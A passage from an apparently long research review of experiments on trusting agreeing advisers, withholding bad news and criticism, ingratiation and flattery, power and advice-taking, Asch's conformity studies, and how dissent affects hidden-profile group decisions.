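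Participants without feedback rated the agreeing advisers as more competent, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate from inaccurate advisers. Accuracy did affect how far the advice moved them, but this effect was of borderline significance and about a third the size of agreement's. Advisers who usually agreed had more influence even when they disagreed, so participants had evidently formed a view of each adviser rather than just dismissing unwelcome opinions one at a time.

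Feedback did not remove the preference for agreement. Participants who heard the tone relied mainly on accuracy, but they too gave agreeing advisers higher ratings and more influence than equally accurate advisers who agreed less. The feedback gave them no reason to do this. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people value agreement even when it is redundant. Their heuristic does not explain this finding.

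A third experiment tested the role of confidence. Each of its three advisers was right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. They differed only in which of her correct answers they supported. The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of those she was confident about and 60% of those she was unsure about. The "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased adviser agreed with 70% of both. The 25 participants who received feedback rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing adviser lowest, which makes sense because people most need support when they are least sure.

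The 23 participants without feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, as the heuristic predicts. They rated him clearly above the unbiased adviser, who unexpectedly came last, but his lead over the anti-bias adviser was not significant, even on a lenient one-tailed test (*p* = 0.07).

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated how the heuristic might affect a whole population. Two groups of simulated people started with opposite biases about which of two answers was more common. When they consulted one another at random, or received outcome feedback, both groups' beliefs became accurate. When feedback was scarce and they preferred to consult those they trusted, the biases persisted, because each group mostly asked its own members. The dots experiments could not test the simulation's assumption that people seek out advisers they trust, because the program decided which adviser spoke.

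### Choosing whom to ask

In the experiments in Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice*, participants first answered questions with two advisers assigned by the program, then chose one of the two before each further piece of advice. Jaquiery ran most of the experiments both with dots and with historical dates. In the dates task, participants said whether a twentieth-century event happened before or after a given year or, in one experiment, marked its date on a timeline. While participants were getting to know the advisers, nobody received outcome feedback in the dots task, and only some did in the dates task.

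| Choice of advisers | Task and outcome feedback | Participants | Share choosing the first-named adviser | Clearly different from 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or inaccurate | Dots, none | 50 | 57% | Yes |
| | Dates, none | 28 | 45% | No |
| | Dates, with feedback | 34 | 67% | Yes |
| Agreeing or disagreeing | Dots, none | 50 | 61% | Yes |
| | Dates, none | 35 | 63% | Yes |
| | Dates, with feedback | 39 | 52% | No |
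| Accurate or agreeing | Dots, none | 50 | 54% | No |
| | Dates, none | 14 | 49% | No |
| | Dates, with feedback | 19 | 81% | Yes |
| Bias-sharing or anti-bias | Dots in the laboratory, none | 24 | 55% | No |
| | Dots online, none | 50 | 47% | No |

Jaquiery preregistered all but one of these experiments, recording the hypotheses before seeing the data. The exception, due to an oversight, was the dots experiment with agreeing and disagreeing advisers. Several predictions failed. Jaquiery had expected people without feedback to choose the accurate adviser over the inaccurate one in both tasks, but they did so only with the dots. One possible reason is that the dates were harder, which would narrow the gap between how often the two advisers agreed with participants. In the dots task, the accurate adviser agreed with them about 8 percentage points more often than the inaccurate one. In the dates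 task, where participants' first answers were right about 60% of the time, the agreement formula gives an expected gap of only about 4 points. Participants answered just 14 questions with each adviser, so the accurate one would have agreed with them on little more than half a question extra, too small a difference to notice.

Jaquiery's most informative failed prediction concerned the choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeing one. In the dots task, the accurate adviser was right 80% of the time. The other agreed with 80% of the participant's answers, whether they were right or wrong, and so was right only about 63% of the time. While participants were getting to know the advisers, advice from the accurate one improved their answers by about five percentage points, and advice from the agreeing one did not improve them. In the dates task, the accurate adviser cut the average error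 by 9.7 years and the agreeing one by 1.5. On average, people without feedback had no preference in either task, though Jaquiery had predicted they would prefer the agreeing adviser.

This average conceals strong preferences in both directions. About half the participants in the dots version chose one adviser more consistently than chance would explain, and they divided fairly evenly between the two. Some apparently looked for agreement and others for a different view. Jaquiery suggests that some may have noticed the accurate adviser's quality because that adviser tended to agree with them when they were confident, although the data did not support this. The heuristic as Pescetelli and Yeung describe it would not have helped them identify the accurate adviser either. A decision-maker who was always 71% sure would give the agreeing adviser an average score of 0.63 and the accurate one 0.55.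 The agreeing adviser would also score higher if the decision-maker's confidence varied between questions and was well calibrated. People who preferred the accurate adviser must have been responding to something else, and several participants in the dates version reported that the agreeing adviser tended to repeat their own answers.

Participants also showed no clear preference for the bias-sharing adviser. In the laboratory, they chose him slightly more often than the anti-bias adviser overall, but the difference was not significant. On questions where they were moderately confident, they chose him 58% of the time, which was significant, though the evidence was weak by a second statistical test. The online version used more participants and more extreme advisers, who agreed with 90% of correct answers at one end of the confidence scale and 50% at the other. There the preference disappeared,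 and most of the few participants with a strong preference chose the anti-bias adviser. The laboratory study also did not reproduce Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that the bias-sharing adviser has more influence. Jaquiery thinks confidence-weighted agreement is unlikely to be the main source of trust in advisers.

Some choices reflected the advisers' positions on the screen more than their advice. In the first dots experiment, participants picked the adviser at the top 65% of the time, a stronger preference than the one for accuracy. The program varied the positions, so this mostly added noise. In the dates task, each adviser stayed in the same place throughout, so position alone could have produced a preference. But it cannot easily explain the differences between people with and without feedback, because both groups used the same screen. Those differences were clear for accurate against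 inaccurate advisers and for accurate against agreeing ones, so the evidence that feedback helps people choose accurate advisers is fairly solid. The 63% preference for agreeing advisers among people without feedback in the dates task is less secure, because it did not differ reliably from the 52% among people with feedback.

Jaquiery concludes that people choose advisers by accuracy when they have a reliable sign of it and by agreement when they don't. The second part needs qualifying, because people without feedback did not, on average, prefer the adviser who agreed with them more when the other was much more accurate. They did prefer that adviser when the other was about as accurate or slightly more accurate.

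### When confirmation earns an adviser nothing

The experiment by Bregolin and colleagues, with 307 participants in Toulouse, gives a stronger reason to doubt that agreement wins trust. They used the jar of coloured balls and the perfect or defective adviser described earlier, with either six or seven green balls out of ten. The adviser, a computer, gave a free opinion about the first ball. Before learning whether that opinion was right, participants decided whether to buy the adviser's opinion about a second ball. A correct guess earned 500 points and the advice cost only 5. The earlier calculation showed that, with seven green balls, only an adviser who had said "green" was worth paying again.

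Participants bought about equally often in both cases. In the last five rounds they named the price they would pay, and that price did not depend on the first opinion either. Some versions had two advisers. When one said "green" and the other "blue", participants should have bought only from the adviser who said "green", but most bought from both or neither.

The 99 participants who had to state the chance that their adviser was perfect showed why. With seven green balls, they rated that chance only 4.8 percentage points higher after "green" than after "blue", when the correct difference is about 20 points. With six, the difference was not significant. About half the participants did not revise their view of the adviser at all, and many stayed at 50%. Participants who thought better of an adviser were no more likely to buy from him. Depending on the version, 22% to 34% of participants always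 bought everything on offer or never bought anything. Many of the others repeated their previous choice if it had preceded a correct guess, even though the advisers were new in every round.

These participants did use the advice when they guessed the ball's colour, and rightly followed "green" more readily than "blue", but they hardly used it to judge how good the adviser was. An expert would therefore gain no extra business from such clients by shading his reports towards the expected answer. For the same reason, they might not protect themselves against an expert who did so anyway.

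### Does it matter whether people care about the answer?

Contrary evidence comes from a randomised trial of investors in *Financial advice and investor beliefs* (Schoar and Sun, 2024). Participants received advice about active investing, which means trying to beat the market, or passive investing, which means tracking it. According to Bregolin and colleagues, participants rated the advice significantly higher when it matched their earlier view of which strategy was best. Bregolin and colleagues point out that investors may want their beliefs confirmed, whereas nobody has any attachment to the colour of a ball. They cite Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), who found that the desire for confirmation can matter as much as accuracy in people's demand for news.

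A personal stake could well explain part of the difference, but people can also rate an adviser who agrees with them more highly without wanting to be proved right. An investor with good reasons for favouring passive funds should think better of an adviser who recommends them, just as a participant who is usually right about the dots should think better of an adviser who agrees with her. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to vary how much people care about a belief while keeping their reasons for it the same.

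People do not seem to need a stake in the answer to trust advisers who agree with them, either. The participants who did so in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments had no reason to care which box held more dots. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, also used a neutral task, about colours, but their advisers were human and slanted their reports towards the expected answer to make their information look better. In some versions, other participants assessed the quality of that information. According to Bregolin and colleagues, these assessments broadly followed Bayes' rule, but the assessors already knew the true colour and had an incentive to judge accurately. The participants in Toulouse judged their advisers without knowing the right answer or having such an incentive, although they could be certain that the computers reported honestly.

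The experiments differ in two other ways that may matter as much as personal stake. Participants in the dots task had already committed to an answer when they heard the adviser, so he was agreeing with them, whereas in Toulouse he was agreeing with the number of green balls on a screen. The dots participants also heard from each adviser about a hundred times, while those in Toulouse judged him on one opinion, which even a perfect reasoner would treat as weak evidence. Asking the Toulouse participants to guess the colour before the adviser spoke could test whether having their own answer is enough to make agreement attractive.

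## Experiments on flattery and withheld criticism

In most of the experiments on trust, the advisers were computer programs that agreed with participants as often as the experimenters chose. Human advisers decide for themselves what to say and can keep quiet.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Participants in their experiment heard that another person should ring home because there was good or bad news, and were less likely to mention the news to him when it was bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as the recipient's earlier behaviour towards the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. The effect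 also appears outside the laboratory. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, cites a study of an agency for disabled people, whose staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award.

People may be reluctant to give bad news because they dread the recipient's distress or because they fear the recipient will think badly of them. Early studies mostly supported the second explanation, but most of them involved strangers. Dibble therefore studied 165 pairs of friends or strangers, in which one person told the other her score on a sham test. Messengers waited longer before reporting a low score, and hesitated about as long with friends as with strangers. The published version, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), again favoured the fear of looking bad. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants,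 found that reluctance was the same whether the recipient made contact in person, by text message or by email, and was more consistent with a private fear of causing distress.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an older field experiment that also suggests fear of blame is not the whole explanation. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders everywhere except Madrid sent on more of the good-news cards than the bad-news cards, although they would presumably never meet the recipient. A manager who promises not to punish critics therefore gives them less to fear for themselves, but they may still worry about hurting her.

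When people do pass on bad news, they may delay it and soften it. In a further experiment by Dibble, 114 participants reported high, middling or low scores, and they took steadily longer to do so as the score fell. People therefore seem both to hurry with good news and to hold back bad news, so early reports will tend to be too cheerful. Dibble also examined videotapes of the pairs and found that messengers questioned the validity of the test only when the score was low, which gave the recipient a reason to ignore the bad news.

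### Underestimating the wish for criticism

People may also withhold criticism because they don't realise how much the other person wants it. *"Just Letting You Know…" Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) begins with a pilot study on a university campus. A researcher with a red line across her nose, chocolate on her face or smeared lipstick chatted with passers-by and gave them a survey. Of the 155 people who later said they had noticed the mark, four had told her about it. Another 57 said they hadn't noticed it, but the researchers doubted this.

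When participants were asked why they had said nothing, 37% of their comments mentioned consequences for themselves, such as seeming rude, and 40% mentioned consequences for the researcher, such as embarrassment. Only 3% mentioned that speaking up might help her. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated how much a person would want to know about such a mark at 5.7 on average. They gave these answers after they had kept quiet, so some may have been excuses.

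In the first main experiment, 721 people who had recently worked full-time each imagined about three of ten work situations, which ranged from sweat stains on a shirt to rude emails. Half the participants (the givers) imagined noticing a colleague's problem and estimated how much the colleague wanted to hear about it. The others (the receivers) imagined having the problem and said how much they would want to be told. In a conference poster, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2020) reported that the givers' estimates were about half a standard deviation lower than the receivers' answers (*d* = 0.49). The two groups still overlapped a great deal. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen receiver would give a higher number than a randomly chosen giver about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*, the gap was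 larger for more consequential problems.

Abi-Esber and colleagues tested whether people who say they want criticism resent it once they hear it. In four later experiments, they asked receivers how they felt before and after hearing the feedback, and found no significant difference in how much receivers valued it. People also underestimated how much close friends, roommates and romantic partners wanted feedback. Potential critics judged the other person's wishes better when they imagined somebody else delivering the message, and better still when they took the other person's perspective. But the researchers wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that neither remedy eliminated the underestimation entirely.

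In the last experiment, participants practised a speech, heard feedback from a partner and then gave a final speech in a competition for money. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that speakers who received more feedback tended to improve more between the two speeches. This fits the idea that withholding feedback harms people, but the partners chose how much feedback to give, and a speaker who practised badly would probably get more comments and also have more room to improve.

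All these experiments concerned problems that the person could fix, did not know about and would benefit from fixing. People are not attached to lipstick on their faces, but the cook is attached to her restaurant, so her friends may be right to expect that she would welcome criticism of it less. Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2022 article, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. The article's author note credits her with a supporting role in conception and writing, and credits only her three co-authors with the investigation.

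### Conforming to a superior for money

In *Ingratiation*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) ran a laboratory experiment to see how often people change their stated opinions to please someone who controls their pay. They recruited 500 students in Lyon, who first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants from 1 to 100, and said how strongly they held each opinion. The experimenters then put them in groups of one superior and three subordinates, and changed the groups after every round so that nobody could build up a relationship.

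In each round, the subordinates learned their superior's opinion on one of the four topics and answered two general-knowledge questions. The superior could look at their quiz results and opinions, and then had to give one of them 10 points and the other two 5 points each. Her pay was fixed, so she had no financial reason to prefer anyone. Eighteen points were worth a euro, so the winner gained only about 28 cents more than each of the others.

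In the baseline version, the superior saw the opinions that the subordinates had originally given. In the ingratiation version, they could privately revise their opinions first, and she knew this but could not tell who had done so. A third version also allowed revisions but awarded the prize at random, which made flattery pointless. Robin and colleagues measured opinion conformity with an index:

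ingratiation index = (initial distance − final distance) / initial distance.

If the superior rates the carbon tax at 80 and a subordinate raises his rating from 30 to 60, the distance between their ratings falls from 50 to 20 and the index is 0.6. Among subordinates whose ratings did not move further from the superior's, the index averaged 0.42 when she awarded the prize and 0.19 when the winner was drawn at random.

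| Rules | Moved closer when the superior chose the winner | Moved closer when chance chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Revising an opinion is free | 57% | 32% |
| Revising an opinion costs 1 point | 30% | 4% |
| The superior's pay depends on quiz results | 59% | Not tested |
| The quiz is a better measure of ability | 62% | Not tested |

Robin and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that most of this conformity was strategic. Since 32% of subordinates moved closer when they had nothing to gain, more than half of the 57% might have done so anyway. The strategic share is slightly over half when measured by the index, which also reflects how far people moved. People who held an opinion strongly were less likely to revise it. Subordinates revised their opinions on immigration more readily than those on music, but mainly when they were more conservative than the superior. Robin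 and colleagues suggest that these subordinates feared disapproval.

The one-point fee reduced conformity by about the same amount in both columns of the table. The columns differed by 25 percentage points without the fee and 26 with it. The fee thus seems to have stopped casual conformity while leaving calculated conformity intact, although different people took part in the two versions.

Subordinates gained a little by conforming to their superior's opinion. In the baseline version, having the opinion closest to the superior's raised a subordinate's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. When subordinates could revise their opinions, the increase was about 10 points, worth about 3 cents per round. Robin and colleagues think superiors may have discounted agreement they suspected was insincere. Having the best quiz result raised the chance of winning by much more, 32 points in the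 baseline version and 35 when opinions could be revised. Of the 71 superiors that Robin and colleagues classified, 21 responded only to the best quiz result, 11 only to the closest opinion, 24 to both and 15 to neither.

Linking superiors' pay to their subordinates' performance led the superiors to reward ability more. A superior now earned 10 points plus half a point for every correct answer from her subordinates. When one subordinate had clearly done best, he won 84% of the time, up from 68%. The superior had already earned the money when she chose the winner, so she may have been showing gratitude. However, holding the opinion closest to hers still helped a subordinate about as much as before, and subordinates conformed just as often. Robin and colleagues conclude that incentive contracts can reduce both favouritism and ingratiation, but their results support only the claim about favouritism.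 Making the quiz more reliable changed little for superiors or subordinates.

The opinions in this experiment were unrelated to the work. A superior who heard false praise for a reggae song might reward the wrong person, but she lost no information she needed for a decision. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, by contrast, the employee skews the estimate his boss relies on.

### How praise affects the person who hears it

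Flattery generally makes people like the flatterer. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) cites two meta-analyses for the finding that ingratiation also brings higher performance ratings: Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) and Higgins and colleagues (2003). When flattery raises a rating without any improvement in the work, it makes the boss's judgement of the flatterer less accurate. But these ratings do not show whether flattery also makes the boss worse at judging other things, such as budgets or sites.

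In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested whether praise still affects people who know it is meaningless. Forty-one participants worked on a task with a computer. Some received praise they believed reflected their performance, others received praise they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest received neutral feedback. Participants who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better than those who received neutral feedback. They responded much like the participants who believed the praise was sincere.

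The models of flattery described earlier imply that a recipient who knows that praise is uninformative should ignore it. Fogg and Nass's participants did not ignore it, even when judging their own performance. This is a direct sign of distorted judgement, but the sample was small and the results were participants' own reports about themselves and the computer. People can feel briefly pleased with their work and still check it carefully afterwards.

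### How observers see a leader who rewards flattery

Flattery can also harm its recipient through other people's reactions. Rogers and colleagues examined these reactions in seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants in all. In a pilot survey of 105 professionals in Singapore, 69% had seen a colleague flatter their leader. Of those, 39% had seen the leader grant the flatterer a favour, and 39% thought the leader was unaware of the flatterer's motive.

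In one of the studies, 164 people each prepared a short presentation for a contest they believed was real, and saw messages in which a supposed rival praised the experimenter and asked for tips. When the experimenter gave the tips, participants rated him or her as more naive than when the experimenter refused (2.7 compared with 1.9 on a seven-point scale). They also thought the laboratory less fair (4.1 compared with 5.2) and were less willing to take part in another study with the same person, but they did not think the experimenter less competent.

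Another study compared flattery with other ways of getting a favour. Its 802 employed participants imagined their own leader receiving a request for help with a promotion. The table shows naivety and fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, and competence as how the participant's opinion of the leader would change, from −3 to +3.

| Person asking | Leader's naivety if the leader refuses / grants the favour | Change in leader's competence | Fairness of the organisation |
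|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the leader | 1.80 / 3.33 | 1.31 / 0.17 | 5.49 / 3.65 |
| Is the leader's nephew | 1.96 / 2.31 | 1.41 / 0.42 | 5.66 / 3.66 |
| Describes strong qualifications | 2.40 / 2.33 | 0.78 / 1.06 | 4.80 / 4.86 |
| Simply asks | 1.85 / 2.66 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 5.20 / 4.11 |

Helping a flatterer damaged the organisation's reputation for fairness about as much as helping a nephew, but only the leader who helped the flatterer looked clearly more naive than one who had simply agreed to a request. The favour itself explained part of that impression, since leaders also looked more naive after helping someone who just asked. In a later study with 590 participants, leaders who granted a favour looked more naive even if the person had earlier said only "I hope you had a great day". Leaders looked significantly more naive when they rewarded gushing praise of their appearance than when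 they rewarded this pleasantry, but the difference was not significant for gushing praise of their work. Rewarding either kind of praise reduced the leader's apparent competence and participants' commitment to the leader more than rewarding the pleasantry did.

Refusing to help a flatterer also made unfamiliar leaders seem less warm than those who helped, but participants saw no such difference in their own established leaders.

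Observers may also misjudge why a leader rewards flattery. The superiors in Lyon knew that subordinates could adjust their opinions, but many still favoured those who agreed with them. A leader who does the same may recognise the flattery and enjoy the agreement anyway.

### Power and the accuracy of decisions

Most of these studies measure liking, rewards or reputation, and few measure whether people make worse decisions after being flattered. Testing this would require flattering some participants at random and scoring everyone's decisions against a known answer. Fogg and Nass assigned the praise but relied on self-reports. Abi-Esber and colleagues scored speeches but did not control the amount of criticism.

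The best evidence on accuracy comes from research on power, which often brings flattery with it. Kelly See and colleagues (2011), in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, ran four studies. In a survey of professionals, those who reported more power took less advice, according to their co-workers. In two experiments, the researchers assigned participants different levels of power, and the more powerful again took less advice, apparently because they were more confident. In the last experiment, their final estimates were also less accurate.

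Ignoring advice tends to make judgements less accurate, even when the adviser is no better informed. Suppose a cook expects to serve 80 lunches a day, her adviser expects 40 and the true number is 62. If she gives his estimate a weight of 0.5, she settles on 60, which is off by 2. If she is confident and gives it a weight of 0.2, she settles on 72, which is off by 10. Her estimate of 72 would have been closer if the true number had been 75, but over many questions two people's errors tend to partly cancel out.

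Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, also reported that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts and novices about equally. Other participants gave experts more weight, as did powerful participants who were encouraged to feel cooperative towards their advisers. Given Harvard's findings about Gino's other work, this result needs independent replication. Both sets of experiments show that feeling powerful can reduce people's use of advice, but neither used flattery to create that feeling, so they don't show that praise has the same effect.

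## Experiments on dissent in groups

When a decision-maker questions several people in the same room, their opinions affect one another. The earlier calculation about three advisers who all say yes assumed that they did not copy one another. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how far people will go along with others when they can see for themselves that the others are wrong.

### One person against a unanimous group

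In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) described an experiment in which seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Only one student in each room was a real participant; the others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 participants followed them in 36.8% of those rounds. About a quarter of the participants never did, while some did nearly every time.

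Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate changed little with more opponents, staying between 31% and 37% for four to fifteen.

A single ally made much more difference. When one other person answered truthfully, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Asch also tested dissenters who gave wrong answers. In one version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and the dissenter chose the worst one. Participants' errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful ally, although nobody else had named the right line. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose the moderately wrong one, errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. Participants may have seen the dissenter's line as a compromise.

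When the ally joined the majority after six rounds, participants gave in about as often as if they had never had his support. Their errors rose less when he instead left the room with an excuse.

People who conformed may not have been foolish. *Asch's Conformity Experiment*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, points out that other people's opinions are often good evidence, and that someone who contradicts several honest observers should suspect his own eyes. But by that reasoning, fifteen honest observers should be more persuasive than three. Asch's participants may have had a reason to think otherwise, since many who conformed suspected that the others were just following the first person to speak, in which case extra answers would add no evidence. This doesn't explain why people conformed much less when a dissenter chose the worst line, since his answer didn't support the right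 one. The essay adds that conformity also drops when people can answer without the group seeing, and both findings suggest that people fear standing out.

Some participants came to believe that the majority was right. Others told Asch that they had gone along to avoid spoiling his results, or had suspected an optical illusion but gone along anyway. When people in a meeting go along for reasons like these, the manager chairing it loses information that they still have. She might recover it by asking each of them separately.

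Later experiments have confirmed the basic result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants and five confederates per group, and found an error rate of 33%. They cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications that found an average of 25%. FORRT's list of replications, under the title *Studies of independence and conformity*, also includes a Bosnian study that found 35.4%. When Franzen and Mader paid participants for correct answers, the error rate fell to 25%. They also describe an older experiment with 90 participants in which payment roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. Most business decisions are closer to the difficult task, because people can't check the answer by looking.

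### Can a wrong opinion improve thinking?

Asch's dissenters helped people to say what they could already see. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth made the bolder claim that hearing a persistent minority view makes people think better even when the minority is wrong. She argued that people who hear a majority view concentrate on the position it proposes, while people who hear a minority view wonder why anyone would hold it, so they reconsider the whole question and notice options that neither side has suggested.

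In one of Nemeth's experiments, participants heard either a majority or a minority describe blue stimuli as green. Those who had heard the minority later gave more word associations to "blue" and "green". The minority was wrong about the colour, so it can't have helped by supplying a right answer. People who produce more word associations don't necessarily make better decisions. But Nemeth also reported that, when solving a problem, people exposed to a minority found correct solutions that the minority had not offered, which is closer to what a decision-maker needs.

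Other researchers have had mixed results. *Minority Influence, Status, and the Generation of Novel Ideas* (2016) reports "some support" for the prediction that groups exposed to minority views produce more novel ideas. In *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, Martin and Hewstone gave participants a problem with one of three solutions, then a second problem with a similar structure, to see whether they would reuse the solution. Martin and Hewstone describe their result as contrary to Nemeth's theory.

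### Facts that only one member knows

A better test of whether wrong dissent helps uses a decision with a right answer that a group can reach only by talking. In a task psychologists call a hidden profile, members can identify the best option only by pooling information that each holds alone. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked students to act as a three-person committee choosing a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten good or bad points of about equal importance, and each committee member received part of the information.

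| Who knows it | Candidate C | Each of candidates A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | 1 good, 3 bad | 4 good |
| Only X | 2 good | 2 bad |
| Only Y | 2 good | 2 bad |
| Only Z | 2 good | 2 bad |
| What any one member sees | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| What the group knows in total | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

C is the best candidate but looks like the worst to each group member, who sees only a share of the information. In pretests, 87% of students who saw all the information chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

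Discussion often fails to solve the problem, though it should. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the task in 1985, found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, and 18% did when the information was divided among them. Part of the reason is probability. If each member of a group of three has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to one member will come up 40% of the time, and a fact known to all three will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). People also prefer to mention facts that support their own choice, and groups often just compare preferences and settle on the most popular one.

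Disagreement could counteract this even if each member mentions every fact that helps her favourite and nothing else. The table shows how the candidates would look in that case to a member who started out favouring A, counting the good points she knows of minus the bad ones.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| After it, if the other two also favour A | +2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
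| After it, if they favour B and D | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After it, if one favours A and one favours C | 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 |

In the group that agrees, nobody has a reason to mention A's faults, so A pulls ahead of B and D and keeps its lead over C. When all three members favour different wrong candidates, they expose the faults of one another's choices, and C draws level with two rivals although nobody has praised C. A member who favours C helps C more, because all eight of the facts that only she knows support her case, and by arguing for it she gives the group the information it most needs. Only four of the eight help a member who favours A.

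### When committees disagree

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether real groups benefit in this way. Much of the earlier evidence, including research on groupthink (excessive agreement-seeking in groups), relied on people's recollections of how much they had disagreed. In this experiment, participants studied their own information for 25 minutes, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed in all their papers. The experimenters then grouped them according to those preferences, told each group that its members held some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and asked for a unanimous decision. They discarded 14 of the 149 groups because of problems with the video recordings, leaving 135.

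| Type of group | Groups that chose C | Average discussion | Share of the facts about C mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) | Not compared | Not compared |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) | 15 minutes | 46% |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) | 26 minutes | 58% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) | 26 minutes | 77% |

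Groups were about 55 percentage points more likely to choose C, the right answer, when their members disagreed at the start and one of them already preferred C than when they all agreed. Disagreement raised the rate by 19 points even when nobody preferred C at first. The other 36 points came from having a member who did. She had no more information than the others and could not have proved her case alone, and a group that simply followed its majority would have ignored her.

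The recordings suggest how each kind of gain came about. Groups that disagreed talked for longer than groups that agreed, mentioned more of the facts (71% compared with 54%) and repeated them more often. In one group that agreed, members named their favourite and finished without mentioning any facts. Among groups where nobody preferred C, those that talked more about the other three candidates also said more about C, and those that said more about C were more likely to choose it. Once Schulz-Hardt and colleagues allowed for how much a group had said about C, disagreement no longer predicted success. Disagreement also made discussions slightly less biased towards shared facts and members' own preferences, but this explained little beyond what the amount of discussion already explained. Groups with a member who favoured C spent more of the discussion on C than other groups that disagreed,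 but did not talk for longer overall.

The experimenters did not control how much each group talked, so these figures cannot prove that extra discussion produced the better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite studies in which more discussion did not help. They think groups also need to discuss the facts with less bias.

The gain from a correct dissenter is large and statistically solid, but the gain when everyone was wrong is much less certain. The reported test gives *p* = 0.044, but Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with such small counts, gives about 0.07. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen C, the difference would not have been significant even by the reported test. The 26% is also barely above the 25% expected if groups chose among the four candidates at random. Disagreement seems to have done more to keep these groups from being misled by their information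 than to lead them to the right answer.

The hidden-profile experiment was designed so that every group that agreed was wrong. It did not test how dissent affects groups that agree because the evidence is clear, as real committees often do. Suppose a committee's first consensus is right four times out of five. Dissent from someone who is also wrong would then raise its success rate by about 19 percentage points when the consensus is wrong, or about 4 points overall. If the same dissent also led the committee to abandon 5% of its correct decisions, the benefit would disappear.

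### Other tests of disagreement in hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus looked for this effect in 1985, before Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did. They tried to create disagreement by giving group members different facts, and expected it to help. But only 12% of the groups with conflicting information found the best option, compared with 24% of those whose information favoured the same wrong one. A later analysis found that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences, so the experiment was a weak test of the effect.

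In a 2002 experiment by several members of the same German team, none of the groups that agreed found the best of three options. Only 5% did when one member disagreed with the other two, while 50% did when all three disagreed. With only three options, one member of a group split three ways always preferred the best one, so this result is not evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong. In the 2006 experiment, one dissenter was as useful as a three-way split. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the best option was easier to recognise there, so groups needed less discussion to find it.

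In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) gave a modified version of the pilot task to 30 groups of people who already knew one another. Half the groups received information that led members to prefer different wrong candidates, and half received information that led them to prefer the same one. Klocke also trained some groups to value facts that only one member knew, trained others not to cling to their first choice, and gave the rest no training. Overall, 57% of groups chose C, and disagreement had no significant effect on the quality of their decisions. Among the ten groups without training, those that disagreed did better, but the difference was significant only by a lenient one-tailed standard (*p* < 0.10). With five groups in each condition, Klocke could easily have missed a real effect, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier one.

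The training results raise doubts about the value of discussion in itself. Both kinds of training led groups to mention more facts, but neither improved their decisions. The number of facts a group mentioned was practically unrelated to whether it chose well. In Klocke's data, groups were more likely to decide well when their members gave weight to facts that contradicted their first choice. This link may be partly an artefact, because Klocke measured that weighting after the decision, using statements such as "I changed my opinion in the face of new arguments". Only 9% of participants preferred C at the start, so nearly everyone who ended up supporting C had changed their opinion.

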